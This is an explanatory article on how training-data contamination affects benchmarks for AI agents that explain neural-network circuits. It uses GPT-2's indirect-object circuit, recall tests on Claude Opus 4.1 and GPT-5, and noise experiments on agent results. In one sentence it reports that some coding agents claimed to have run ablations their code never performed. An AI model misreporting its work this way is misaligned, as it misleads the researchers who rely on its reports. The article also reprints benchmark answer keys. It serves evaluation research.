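# Training-data contamination in benchmarks for automated interpretability agents

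## What is an interpretability agent, and how is one scored?

An interpretability agent is a language model that runs experiments on another neural network and writes an explanation of how that network works. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network and not just its outputs. People have mostly done it by hand, and it has usually taken several researchers a long time to explain how even a small model completes one kind of sentence.

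Researchers usually test an agent's explanations by giving it a network that people have already explained and checking whether it reaches the same explanation. But those explanations are public, and language models learn from public text. A benchmark is contaminated when its answers, or close descriptions of them, are in a model's training data, because the model may then score well from memory. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that interpretability is especially exposed to this problem because the literature has only a few well-studied cases to test on.

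Every test of an interpretability agent involves two models. The agent runs on the backbone model, whose training data may contain the answers to the test. The target model is the network the agent has to explain.

### Heads, layers, circuits and features

Most target models are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token's position. This vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

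$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has made its addition. Because the layers only ever add, a researcher can treat the final state as a sum and ask what each part put in.

The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. A head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a set of weights over the tokens so far, then writes a transformed copy of the information at the heavily weighted ones. The query and key matrices determine the weights, and the value and output matrices determine what the head writes. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time and transforms the information already there. MLP layers often retrieve stored facts. Below, "component" usually means one attention head or one MLP layer.

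A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one task. Researchers also study features, which are directions in a model's activations that respond to a recognisable concept. They turned to features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts.

### One sentence in GPT-2 small

A model given the line "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue it with "Mary". This task, indirect object identification (IOI), has become a standard test case. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small does it. The model, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 generated sentences of this type, it preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

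The procedure they found is to identify the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The circuit that implements it has 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, with both counts starting from zero. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John.

| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
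| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went" |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went", and so detect the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", pick up the repetition signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
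| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Push down the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | eight others | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

The account is good but incomplete. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads outside the circuit with averages, the model kept 87% of its normal margin between the two names. But a search for weak spots found groups of heads whose removal hurt the circuit far more than it hurt the whole model, so something outside the 26 heads can perform part of the task.

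### Three standard tools

Attention patterns are the easiest evidence to collect, because a researcher only has to pick a head and a position and read off the weights. The name movers put an average weight of 0.59 on the right name at the final "to", which first suggested their function. A pattern shows which tokens a head attends to, but not what the head does with the information it gets from them.

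The logit lens addresses the second question. A transformer turns its last hidden state into a prediction by normalising it and multiplying by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The lens applies the same two steps early, to a hidden state $h_t^{(l)}$ at layer $l$ and position $t$:

$$p_t^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_t^{(l)})\big)$$

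Here LN is the final layer normalisation, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers can also apply the lens to the output of a single component. For a name mover in the example, it should rank "Mary" at or near the top. Barez and colleagues caution that states in the middle of a network may not be in the format that the last layer expects, and that the model may not use a token even if an observer can decode it.

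Activation patching tests causes. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt, but replaces the output of one component with the output it had on a different prompt, and measures the change. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the effect of a set of components $S$ on input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f_\theta(x)\big) - M\big(f_\theta(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model, $\tilde h_S$ is the substituted activation and $M$ is some measure of performance. For the example, $M$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and the second prompt might be "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to", in which no name repeats. A large positive effect means that the component was helping. Wang and colleagues used a finer version that patches only certain paths out of a head. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 cut the margin sharply, while patching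 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

Patching can mislead too. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. Someone who ran only that experiment might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

### From labelling neurons to designing experiments

Language models were first used in this field to write labels. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Each description was scored on how well it could be used to predict the neuron's activity on new text. Most scored poorly, and OpenAI said it would like models to "form, test, and iterate on fully general hypotheses" as a human researcher does. The same year, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues released *FIND* (2023), a benchmark on which language-model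 agents experiment on functions and then describe them. The agents could form and test hypotheses, but they failed to describe many of the functions adequately. An overlapping group then built MAIA, the agent in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), which writes and runs small programs to experiment on parts of vision models. On the project page, the group contrasts MAIA with learned labelling systems, including their own earlier one, which mainly supply a hypothesis in one shot and do not test it causally. By November 2025, specialised systems were no longer necessary. In a conference talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) reported that general coding agents would already look for a circuit when told to, and that the bottleneck had moved to reviewing and trusting their results. Some agents reported running ablations (experiments that remove a component)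 when their code contained none.

### One agent in detail

The agent that Haklay and colleagues described in March 2026 has to explain what each component of a circuit does, but it does not search for the circuit itself. It receives a list of the components that earlier researchers identified, plus 20 prompts from the task, and studies the components one at a time. Its backbone model is Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in 2025.

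The agent begins with attention patterns and logit-lens readings for ten of the prompts. In each round, it analyses the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and requests new experiments, giving a reason for each. A separate program runs the experiments on the target model and returns the numbers. The agent can use all three tools, and a helper function that lists token positions, on the supplied prompts or on sentences of its own. Its instructions require patching, on the grounds that observation cannot establish a causal role. The run ends when the agent submits a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments.

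Haklay and colleagues printed part of an agent's run on head 9.9, one of the name movers. The opening data showed that, at the final "to", the head put attention weights of 0.81 to 0.87 on the person who was not giving, and that the logit lens often gave that person's name a probability above 0.9. The agent proposed five readings, including that the head was specific to acts of giving, that it found "the other person" whatever the verb, and that it favoured the first name mentioned. It then tried other verbs ("Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to"), swapped the order of the names, added a third person and ran patching. Its final hypothesis was that 9.9 is a mechanism for "human recipient identification", active after action verbs and inactive for companies or celestial bodies. Removing the head's contribution lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.08 to 0.16.

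The agent's description recognisably paraphrases the published finding, with one difference. Wang and colleagues report that the name mover heads copy the name they attend to, and that the S-inhibition heads upstream turn their attention away from the repeated name. The agent credited head 9.9 itself with picking out the person who is not acting, which is an easy mistake to make when studying one head at a time.

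Once every component has a description, a second call to Claude Opus 4.1 clusters the components by shared function, separately for each token position, and describes each cluster. It uses only the descriptions and their attached evidence.

For comparison, Haklay and colleagues built a one-shot system on the same backbone model. They ran all the tools in advance on ten prompts, with ten randomly drawn counterfactual prompts for the patching. Claude then had to describe the component in a single pass, from that output alone.

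### Scoring against published explanations

Replication-based evaluation scores an agent by how well its explanations agree with those human researchers have published. Benchmarks in machine-learning engineering and astrophysics are based on the same idea. Haklay and colleagues took six published circuit analyses, each with named clusters of components and a description of what each cluster does.

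| Task | Target model | Components | Published clusters | What the target model must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | Name the recipient |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | Name the recipient |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 | Give a war an end year later than its start year |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | Supply the last letter of a three-letter acronym |
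| Colored Objects | GPT-2 Medium (GPT-2 XL in the paper's appendix) | 27 heads | 3 | Recall the colour of an object on a list |
| Entity Tracking | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | Say which object is in a given box |

The first row has 18 heads and not 26 because Haklay and colleagues left out the eight backup name movers.

A judge model, GPT-5, compares each of the agent's explanations with the published descriptions of all the clusters in that circuit and picks the description that fits best. It can match several explanations to the same description.

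Three measures come out of this. Component functionality accuracy is the share of single-component explanations that the judge matches to the right published cluster. Cluster functionality accuracy does the same for the agent's clusters. The judge matches each cluster's description to a published one, and the score is the fraction of the cluster's members that really belong there, averaged over the $m$ clusters that the agent formed:

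$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{r_1}{n_1}+\frac{r_2}{n_2}+\dots+\frac{r_m}{n_m}\right)$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of components in the agent's cluster $j$, and $r_j is the number of those that belong to the published cluster the judge matched it to. If the agent groups heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 with head 10.7, and the judge matches that cluster to the name movers, it scores 0.75, because three of the four heads are name movers and 10.7 is a negative name mover.

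Component assignment accuracy does not use the judge. An algorithm matches the agent's clusters to the published ones so that as many components as possible agree, and the score is the fraction that do. It measures whether the agent grouped the right components together, regardless of the functions it attributed to them.

Picking from a short list is a fairly easy test, since a random choice would be right one time in six on IOI in GPT-2 small and half the time on Greater-Than. The two published Greater-Than clusters also separate the four MLP layers from the eight heads, so an agent could get a perfect assignment score by sorting the components by type, without running anything.

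Haklay and colleagues ran the component analysis three times per task and the clustering five times per analysis. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in all, about 14 per component over four or five rounds. Both systems appeared competitive with the human analyses, although neither matched them consistently. The agent that designed its own experiments did about as well as the system that read a fixed printout, with no consistent gain from the extra autonomy.

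There are innocent explanations for that. In the run on head 9.9, the opening data already contained most of what the judge needed to choose "name mover" from a list of six, and later rounds mainly refined the answer in ways the scoring can't measure. Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to test its ideas on new sentences a real advantage over the one-shot system, but they point out that comparing final answers can't reward it. Interest in such agents has continued, as in the June 2026 paper *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*

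### Four ways to the same answer

Suppose an agent reports that head 9.9 copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The agent may have worked this out from attention weights and patching results, recalled it from training, or, if it has a search tool, looked up the paper during the run. It may also have made an informed guess, since anyone who knows roughly how transformers work and sees that the task is to repeat a name will expect some late head to copy it. The judge sees only the final description, so it gives the same mark in every case. That mark measures agreement with the published account, which may itself be wrong in places.

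Haklay and colleagues ruled out lookup by giving Claude no access to search or retrieval, but this could not rule out the other two shortcuts. Without any experimental results, Claude Opus 4.1 could list the heads of the IOI circuit and their roles, so a good score on that task could reflect either skill at running experiments or knowledge of the paper from training.

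## How much of the published literature can the models recite?

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, the model had many chances to learn the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues gave the head numbers in the running text of their paper, within a few lines of what each head does, and linked to their code in the abstract. An appendix lists the backup name movers, such as heads 9.0 and 10.10.

Tutorials then repeated the answer in a handier form. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for TransformerLens, the software library that Haklay and colleagues later used to build their agent's tools, walks through a quick version of the IOI analysis and then the paper's categories, with head numbers for several of them. At one point it mistakenly gives 5.0 as an induction head, where the paper has 5.5. It also links to an interview with the researchers and a Twitter thread by one of them. Wu (2023),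 in *IOI with DAS*, set out to replicate the main findings with a second library. Forum posts and surveys repeat the outline of 26 heads in seven groups. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists the circuit in its table of known circuits, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) retells the heads' roles as a textbook example.

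Software and benchmarks add to the published material that models can learn from. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, calls IOI the most-replicated task in its area and checks six search algorithms by how much their top-scoring heads overlap with the canonical list. The benchmark that Haklay and colleagues built is also a source of leakage, because their appendix prints the components, cluster names and reference descriptions for all six tasks. A model trained on text from after March 2026 may have the whole answer key in its training data. The benchmark data for *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* were also released publicly.

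This problem extends beyond circuits. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, concludes that contamination affects benchmarks of reproduction and discovery most, because their targets come from published papers that are very likely in the training data. The survey treats searching the live web during a test as a separate problem, which can inflate scores even on a benchmark that was uncontaminated when it was built.

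### What brings the answer back

A model trained on a paper may not reproduce its findings unless the prompt cues them, and circuit benchmarks provide unusually good cues.

The wording of the indirect object identification (IOI) task is the most obvious thing a model could recite. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in first names from a list of 100 and a place and an object from a short list of common words. Other researchers have since reused the format. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) draws on a public dataset of 26 million IOI sentences, and Dahiya (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, introduces the task by repeating the example of Mary, John, the store and the drink word for word. Changing the names does little to disguise the task, because the template is as recognisable as the names.

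The target model's name matters because the same head number refers to a different head in each network. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers of 12 heads, and both have a published IOI circuit. Head 7.9 happens to be an S-inhibition head in both, but head 10.7 is a name mover in Pythia-160M and a negative name mover in GPT-2 small. An agent that remembered the wrong paper would give head 10.7 the opposite function.

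The agent also has to be told the head number, because the tools take a layer and a head as arguments. "Layer 9, head 9" next to a sentence about one person giving something to another is almost enough to identify a specific paper.

Head numbers also make recall measurable. A transformer layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so renumbering the heads within a layer would not change what the network computes. Someone who understands transformers very well might predict that a late head copies the recipient's name, but could not work out whether it is head 9 or head 4. If a model gives many correct numbers without running an experiment, it almost certainly remembers them.

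### The recall test

Haklay and colleagues ran this test on Claude Opus 4.1 through the API, without web access. They told Claude that it was a mechanistic interpretability researcher and asked for "everything you know about the IOI (Indirect Object Identification) circuit". They included the Mary and John sentence in the prompt and asked Claude to list every attention head it could, give the role of each, and explain step by step how the circuit works. The prompt did not name the target model or the paper, but Claude correctly named both.

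The table sets the two printed replies against the 18 heads that the benchmark uses.

| Published role | Published heads | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | All three, plus 1.4 and 2.2 (wrong) | None |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Both | 0.1 and 0.10 (wrong) |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | All four | 5.8, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | All four | 7.9, plus 7.6 (wrong) |
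| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | All three | 9.6, 9.9 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Neither | 10.7 |
| **Heads in the right role** | **18** | **16** | **6** |

Claude put 16 of the circuit's 18 heads in the right role. It also wrongly listed 1.4 and 2.2 as duplicate token heads. Head 1.4 is not in the circuit, and 2.2 is a previous token head, which Claude also listed correctly. Of the 17 distinct heads it named, 16 belong to the circuit. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so 17 drawn at random would include on average $17 \times 18/144 \approx 2.1$ circuit heads.

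The comparison changes little if we replace the random draw with an informed guesser who knows roughly which layers do what. If the guesser picks the same number of heads in each layer as Claude did, but chooses at random within the layer, the expected number of hits rises only to about 2.6.

The two heads Claude missed are the negative name movers, and it may have known those too. The reply that Haklay and colleagues print stops after the induction heads, without a closing tag or the step-by-step account the prompt requested, so the end may be missing. They say Claude recalled all the previously identified roles, which is slightly more than the printed reply supports.

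In its scratchpad, where the prompt asked it to organise its knowledge before answering, Claude wrongly describes IOI as a task in which the model should predict the *repeated* name, rather than the other one. Its answer then describes the task correctly. Still, since Claude could misstate the task and then list 16 heads correctly, it was not deriving the heads from the task.

GPT-5 remembered much less. It named ten heads, and eight of them were among the 18. A random draw of ten would include 1.25 of the 18 on average, and the chance of getting eight or more by luck is below one in a million, so GPT-5 was remembering too. But it gave only six of the eight the right role, mislabeling two duplicate token heads as previous token heads. It also listed 7.6, which is not in the circuit, as an S-inhibition head alongside 7.9, and left out 10.0, one of the three main name movers. It called 10.10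 a backup name mover, which is correct according to Wang and colleagues, but the benchmark leaves out the backup heads.

Even six is a generous count, because GPT-5 gave head 10.7 the right label but described it as pushing down the subject's name, which would help the model answer correctly. The head actually works against the correct answer. GPT-5 also attributed the circuit to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, and cited TransformerLens tutorials among its sources. A model's account of where it learned something isn't reliable evidence, but learning from secondary sources would be consistent with this mixture of correct numbers and confused roles.

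The gap between 16 and 6 arose even though both models came out in 2025 and had years of public writing on IOI to learn from. Anyone planning a benchmark therefore can't infer how well a particular backbone model knows an answer from the fact that the answer is public. They have to ask the model, preferably many times. Haklay and colleagues print one reply from each model, and a single sample can understate what a model knows.

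No one seems to have published the same test for a backbone model newer than these two. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but dropped the two IOI tasks from its benchmark because the agents might have memorised them. That was a sensible precaution, but it leaves those models' recall unmeasured. More text about IOI was available to train newer models, so the safe assumption is that they can recall the circuit at least as well as Claude Opus 4.1 could.

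### A judge that has read the paper

GPT-5 is also the judge model in the benchmark, so its memory could affect the scores by a second route, whatever the agent knows.

The judge, GPT-5, is given the published descriptions, so it does not need to recall them. But the agent's explanation can contain the head number. The final hypothesis on head 9.9 begins with "Layer 9, Head 9" and repeats those words in its closing summary. If the judge receives that text unchanged, it can ignore the explanation and use the head number to match even a vague or mistaken account of 9.9 to "name mover".

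This does not necessarily raise every score. GPT-5 misremembered heads 0.1 and 0.10 as previous token heads, so its memory could lead it to match a correct explanation of either head to the wrong description. The effect is probably small when an explanation is clear, and largest when it is vague enough to fit several descriptions. An easy test would be to give the judge the head number with the explanation blanked out and count how often it picks the published role.

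Using more judges helps with a different problem, which is that language models tend to favour their own writing. This is partly why, in the June 2026 benchmark, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each explanation separately and the lower grade counted. Both were also backbone models in the same experiments. Human raters checked a sample of 17 components, and their grades for the component descriptions agreed well with the judges' (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For a famous circuit, though, both judges could recall the same paper, and taking the lower grade would not correct for that.

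### A circuit that Claude did not recognise

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude the same kind of question several times about the circuit for Entity Tracking, a task about objects in boxes. Each time, Claude said it did not recognise the circuit and could not give head numbers. It then explained how such a circuit would have to work.

In the printed reply, early heads tie each object to its box. Middle heads copy that link to positions where later heads can use it. When the final question names a box, the network locates the earlier mention of that box, and late heads copy the box's contents to the end of the prompt.

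The published circuit has four groups of heads. Structure reader heads gather information about each box's sentence, and position detector heads use it to find the right object's position. Position transmitter heads pass that position to the value fetcher heads, which attend to the object there and copy it to the output.

Claude's sketch gets the overall shape and the last step right, but the middle is wrong. In the sketch, the network copies the object's identity onto the box label. In the published account, it passes along a *position* and fetches the object only at the end. Claude also placed the late heads in layers 8 to 11, which would suit a 12-layer network such as GPT-2 small, but the target model is LLaMA-7B, whose value fetchers sit in layers 14 to 29. The sketch looks like an informed guess, since its outline is plausible but it gives no head numbers and fits the wrong network.

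Claude's reply about Entity Tracking is weaker evidence of ignorance than the IOI reply is of knowledge. Claude was invited to admit gaps and not speculate. The prompt didn't mention LLaMA-7B, and it used the name "the Entity Tracking circuit", while the original paper's title begins with fine-tuning. The question was how the circuit predicts "the correct indirect object", a phrase left over from the IOI version. Claude might have recalled more with a better prompt.

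Haklay and colleagues print no replies for the other four circuits. They report only that Claude could often infer plausible functions in tasks where it did not acknowledge knowing the findings. The measurements so far are therefore narrow. Claude can recite one circuit almost whole, it could not recite another from a poor cue, and there are no counts for the remaining four.

### Few circuits, few roles

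Informed guessing works well here because the few published circuits resemble each other. Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the agent with few hypotheses to choose from.

Four of the eight heads in the published Acronyms circuit are also in the IOI circuit, because both tasks use the same target model. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 are previous token heads in IOI and do much the same job for acronyms. Heads 9.9 and 10.10, a name mover and a backup name mover in IOI, are "letter movers" in the Acronyms circuit. An agent that had memorised the IOI paper but never seen the Acronyms paper could therefore describe half of the Acronyms circuit fairly well.

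The same roles recur in different networks. In five of the six published circuits, a group of late heads finds the word that answers the question and copies it to the end. In the sixth, Greater-Than, the heads carry the start year to the end so that the MLP layers can compare it. Without running anything, an agent could give every component the same explanation, "this component brings the relevant item from earlier in the prompt to the final position." If the judge matched that sentence to the group it fits best, the sizes of the groups would determine the agent's component functionality accuracy.

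| Task | Group that fits the guess | Components in it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Year identification | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| Entity Tracking | Value fetchers | 40 of 64 | 63% |
| Acronyms | Letter movers | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Colored Objects | Mover heads | 11 of 27 | 41% |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | Name movers | 4 of 14 | 29% |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Name movers | 3 of 18 | 17% |

These figures are calculated, not measured in experiments, and a strict judge might not accept such a general sentence. But a real agent could do better without any experiments, for example by giving early heads a different role from late ones. The table also shows why a recall test alone can't establish that a benchmark is sound. Entity Tracking, which Claude did not recognise, is one of the easiest tasks to guess. IOI in GPT-2 small, the only one of the six that Claude can recite from memory, is the hardest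 to guess this way.

### Recall is easy to miss

Haklay and colleagues found the memorisation only because they asked about it directly. They list three aspects of the agents' ordinary behaviour that would otherwise have led them to overlook it.

Claude never stated during the analysis that it recognised the IOI task. This may be partly because its instructions were to base its hypotheses and conclusions only on experiment results. An agent that followed them would leave its memories out of the write-up, even if those memories had shaped its hypotheses.

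Most of the explanations also did not use the original paper's terms. One exception was the one-shot system's description of head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. A search for the paper's terms would find that description but miss phrases like "human recipient identification", which the agent used for the same head.

Haklay and colleagues were most surprised that both systems still made mistakes despite having effectively memorized the answers. In the recall test, for example, Claude, the agent's backbone model, correctly said that the S-inhibition heads suppress the repeated name, while the agent had wrongly credited head 9.9.

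The agent may have made such mistakes because it followed its data where the data disagreed with its memory. But it may also have failed to recall what it had memorized because its prompt lacked a cue. The recall prompt named the circuit and asked for everything known about it, while the agent's prompt described a single head and asked for experiments. Because an imperfect score is compatible with either explanation, Haklay and colleagues then corrupted the experimental results with noise and observed the effect on the answers.

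## Does an agent that knows the answer still use its experiments?

Claude Opus 4.1 could assign 16 of the 18 IOI heads to the right role from memory, but an agent built on it may still have worked out what head 9.9 does from attention weights and patching results. However many experiments the agent ran, it wasn't using them if it would have given the same explanation had the results been different.

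A transcript can't show whether an agent used its experiments, because it records only one set of results. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove that for any record of an agent's steps and final answer, two agents could produce exactly that record on the original data even though only one of them would respond if the data changed. A grader that sees only the original run has to give both the same mark.

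Transcripts are better for detecting when an agent ignores its evidence. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the reasoning steps of science agents in eight domains. The agents, which ran on models from 2024 and 2025, ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of transcripts and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. Agents that explain circuits looked better in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, where human raters judged whether each hypothesis followed from the agent's own observations. Agents built on the three proprietary models averaged 1.94 out of 2. But a hypothesis that fits the observations can still come from memory, particularly if the memory is correct.

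Taking evidence away is more informative. When the same researchers removed the stage in which the agent inspects a component before forming a hypothesis, the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described the circuit's overall task fell from 75% to 57%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 63% to 59%. The agent could still test its hypotheses on the target model, so these results don't show how it performs without experiments. The researchers also tried Claude Code, a general coding agent, without a prescribed procedure. In 4 of 31 runs, it never loaded the target model and inferred the task from the examples of inputs and outputs. The target models were small and purpose-built, with no famous published circuit, so it was making an informed guess rather than recalling the answer. Over all 31 runs, Claude Code described the task correctly as often as the structured agent did.

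### Shuffling the results

Haklay and colleagues left the experiments in place but corrupted their results before Claude saw them. Each of the three tools returns a list of numbers: attention weights on the tokens of the sentence, logit-lens probabilities for the whole vocabulary, or the change in each token's probability after patching. Haklay and colleagues randomly permuted each list, so that the same numbers sat next to the wrong tokens, and mixed the permuted list with the real one:

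$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result}+\alpha\cdot\text{permuted result}$$

At $\alpha=0$ Claude saw the true results, and at $\alpha=1$ only the shuffled ones. The agent and the one-shot system each ran on IOI in GPT-2 small at seven noise levels (0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1), with three random seeds per level. The seeds changed the example sentences as well as the shuffles. The metric was component functionality accuracy, averaged over the heads.

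Accuracy hardly dropped up to $\alpha=0.7$. Above that it fell substantially for both systems, and additional seeds gave similar curves.

### What a careful reader could recover

Haklay and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat part of the curve. Claude may have filled in from memory what the noise obscured, or it may have recovered the real pattern from the noisy numbers, which is easier than it sounds.

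In GPT-2, the sentence about Mary and John has 15 tokens, counting a marker at the start. Take an idealised name mover that puts 0.85 of its attention on "Mary" and spreads the other 0.15 evenly over the remaining 14 tokens. If every prompt gets its own random shuffle, the shuffled weight at any position averages 1/15 over many prompts. At $\alpha=0.7$, the average weight on the right name is therefore

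$$0.3\times 0.85+0.7\times\tfrac{1}{15}\approx 0.30$$

and the average weight on each of the other tokens is

$$0.3\times\tfrac{0.15}{14}+0.7\times\tfrac{1}{15}\approx 0.05$$

The right name still stands out by six to one.

A single printout is more confusing than the average because in 14 out of 15 shuffles the large weight lands on a wrong token, which leaves two peaks.

| $\alpha$ | Right name, average over prompts | Each other token, average | Right name, one printout | False peak, one printout |
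|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.85 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.85 |

Once $\alpha$ passes 0.5, the false peak is the higher one, so someone who looked only at the top token would already be wrong at $\alpha = 0.6$. But comparing ten prompts would show that the smaller peak always falls on the recipient's name, while the larger one changes position from prompt to prompt.

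The logit lens would be even easier to read. Its shuffle covers GPT-2's whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the false peak almost always lands on a word unrelated to the sentence. If the true probability of "Mary" is 0.9, then at $\alpha=0.7$ the printout would show some irrelevant word at 0.63 and "Mary" at 0.27. To identify the true answer, Claude would only have to check which of the two words appears in the prompt.

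Current models can combine evidence in this way. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that reasoning models update probabilities correctly and stay consistent over ten or more data points, although models that answer without reasoning violate Bayes' rule. A noisy printout is messier than a probability problem with a known solution, but the prompt asked the agent to write an analysis after each round of results.

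A small drop in performance at low noise is therefore weak evidence of recall, because an agent with no memory of the paper could produce the same flat curve by reading its experimental results carefully.

Accuracy on individual heads would be more informative than the average. A head that puts only 0.30 of its attention on its main target would average 0.14 there at $\alpha=0.7$, compared with 0.06 elsewhere. Claude should have failed on such heads first if it was reading the data, whereas its accuracy should have depended more on which heads it knew if it was using memory.

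It would also be useful to test the same noise levels on Entity Tracking, whose circuit Claude did not recognise. If accuracy there also held up to a noise level of 0.7, memory would not be needed to explain why accuracy holds under noise. Haklay and colleagues ran the noise experiment on one task with one backbone model, so they had no curve from a case without memory for comparison.

### What the fall at high noise shows

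The noise did not change the example sentences or the head numbers, so everything that might prompt Claude to remember the paper was still there. If Claude had simply recited the published roles, it would have scored as well at $\alpha=1$ as at 0. Its scores fell, so it was not simply reciting them. The fall also eases the worry about the judge model, because corrupting the agent's data would not have lowered the scores if GPT-5 had been matching explanations to published roles by head number alone.

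The agent could still have used memory to choose among readings of the data. An agent that half-remembers the name movers has a reason to prefer a peak of 0.26 on "Mary" to one of 0.60 on "store". When the data no longer suggest any sensible reading, the agent can't use memory this way, so accuracy falls even if memory had been helping all along. The losses in accuracy at 0.8 and 0.9 are some evidence against this, because a clean name mover would still leave a visible trace of the right name at those levels, and an agent that knew the answer should have needed only a hint. But many heads in the circuit are less clean.

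The agent may also have disregarded what it remembered because the data looked wrong. An agent that followed its instruction to rely only on experimental results would have reported the nonsensical data it was given.

Research on other tasks doesn't settle how likely this is. *Task Matters* (2025) found that the less plausible a supplied passage is, the more a model relies on its own knowledge. If that carried over, heavy noise should have driven Claude back to the published answer and its score should have recovered. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), by contrast, found that every model it tested overreacted to incoming data compared with a rational agent. Claude's fall in accuracy fits the second finding better, but the tasks are very different.

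Haklay and colleagues correctly conclude that memorisation alone can't explain the results. They also take the fall as a sign that both systems relied more on experimental evidence than on memory. That is a fair description of the runs with heavy noise, but it is less certain for ordinary runs, which use clean data and produce the benchmark scores. An agent that abandons its memory when noise makes the data meaningless may still rely on it when the data are clean and agree with the paper.

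### Making the published answer false

A better test would give the agent clean data that contradict the published answer. The agent's explanation would then show whether it relied on memory or on its experiments. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) applies a similar idea to altered scientific laws.

Zhang and Li ran a test of this kind on agents that analyse single-cell biology data. They took 18 multiple-choice questions from an existing benchmark and made edited versions of each data file. One version kept the evidence for the answer but shuffled and renamed irrelevant details. Another removed the evidence, for example by deleting the relevant gene, and a third reversed it so that the data supported a different option. They checked every edit with a statistic chosen in advance, then ran the same agent on all the versions.

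Their main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA), gives credit only if the agent passes on all three counts:

$$\mathrm{EGA}=\Pr\big[\,a(E)=c^\star\ \wedge\ \big(a(E_w)\neq a(E)\ \vee\ \mathrm{flag}(E_w)\big)\ \wedge\ a(E_r)=c'\,\big]$$

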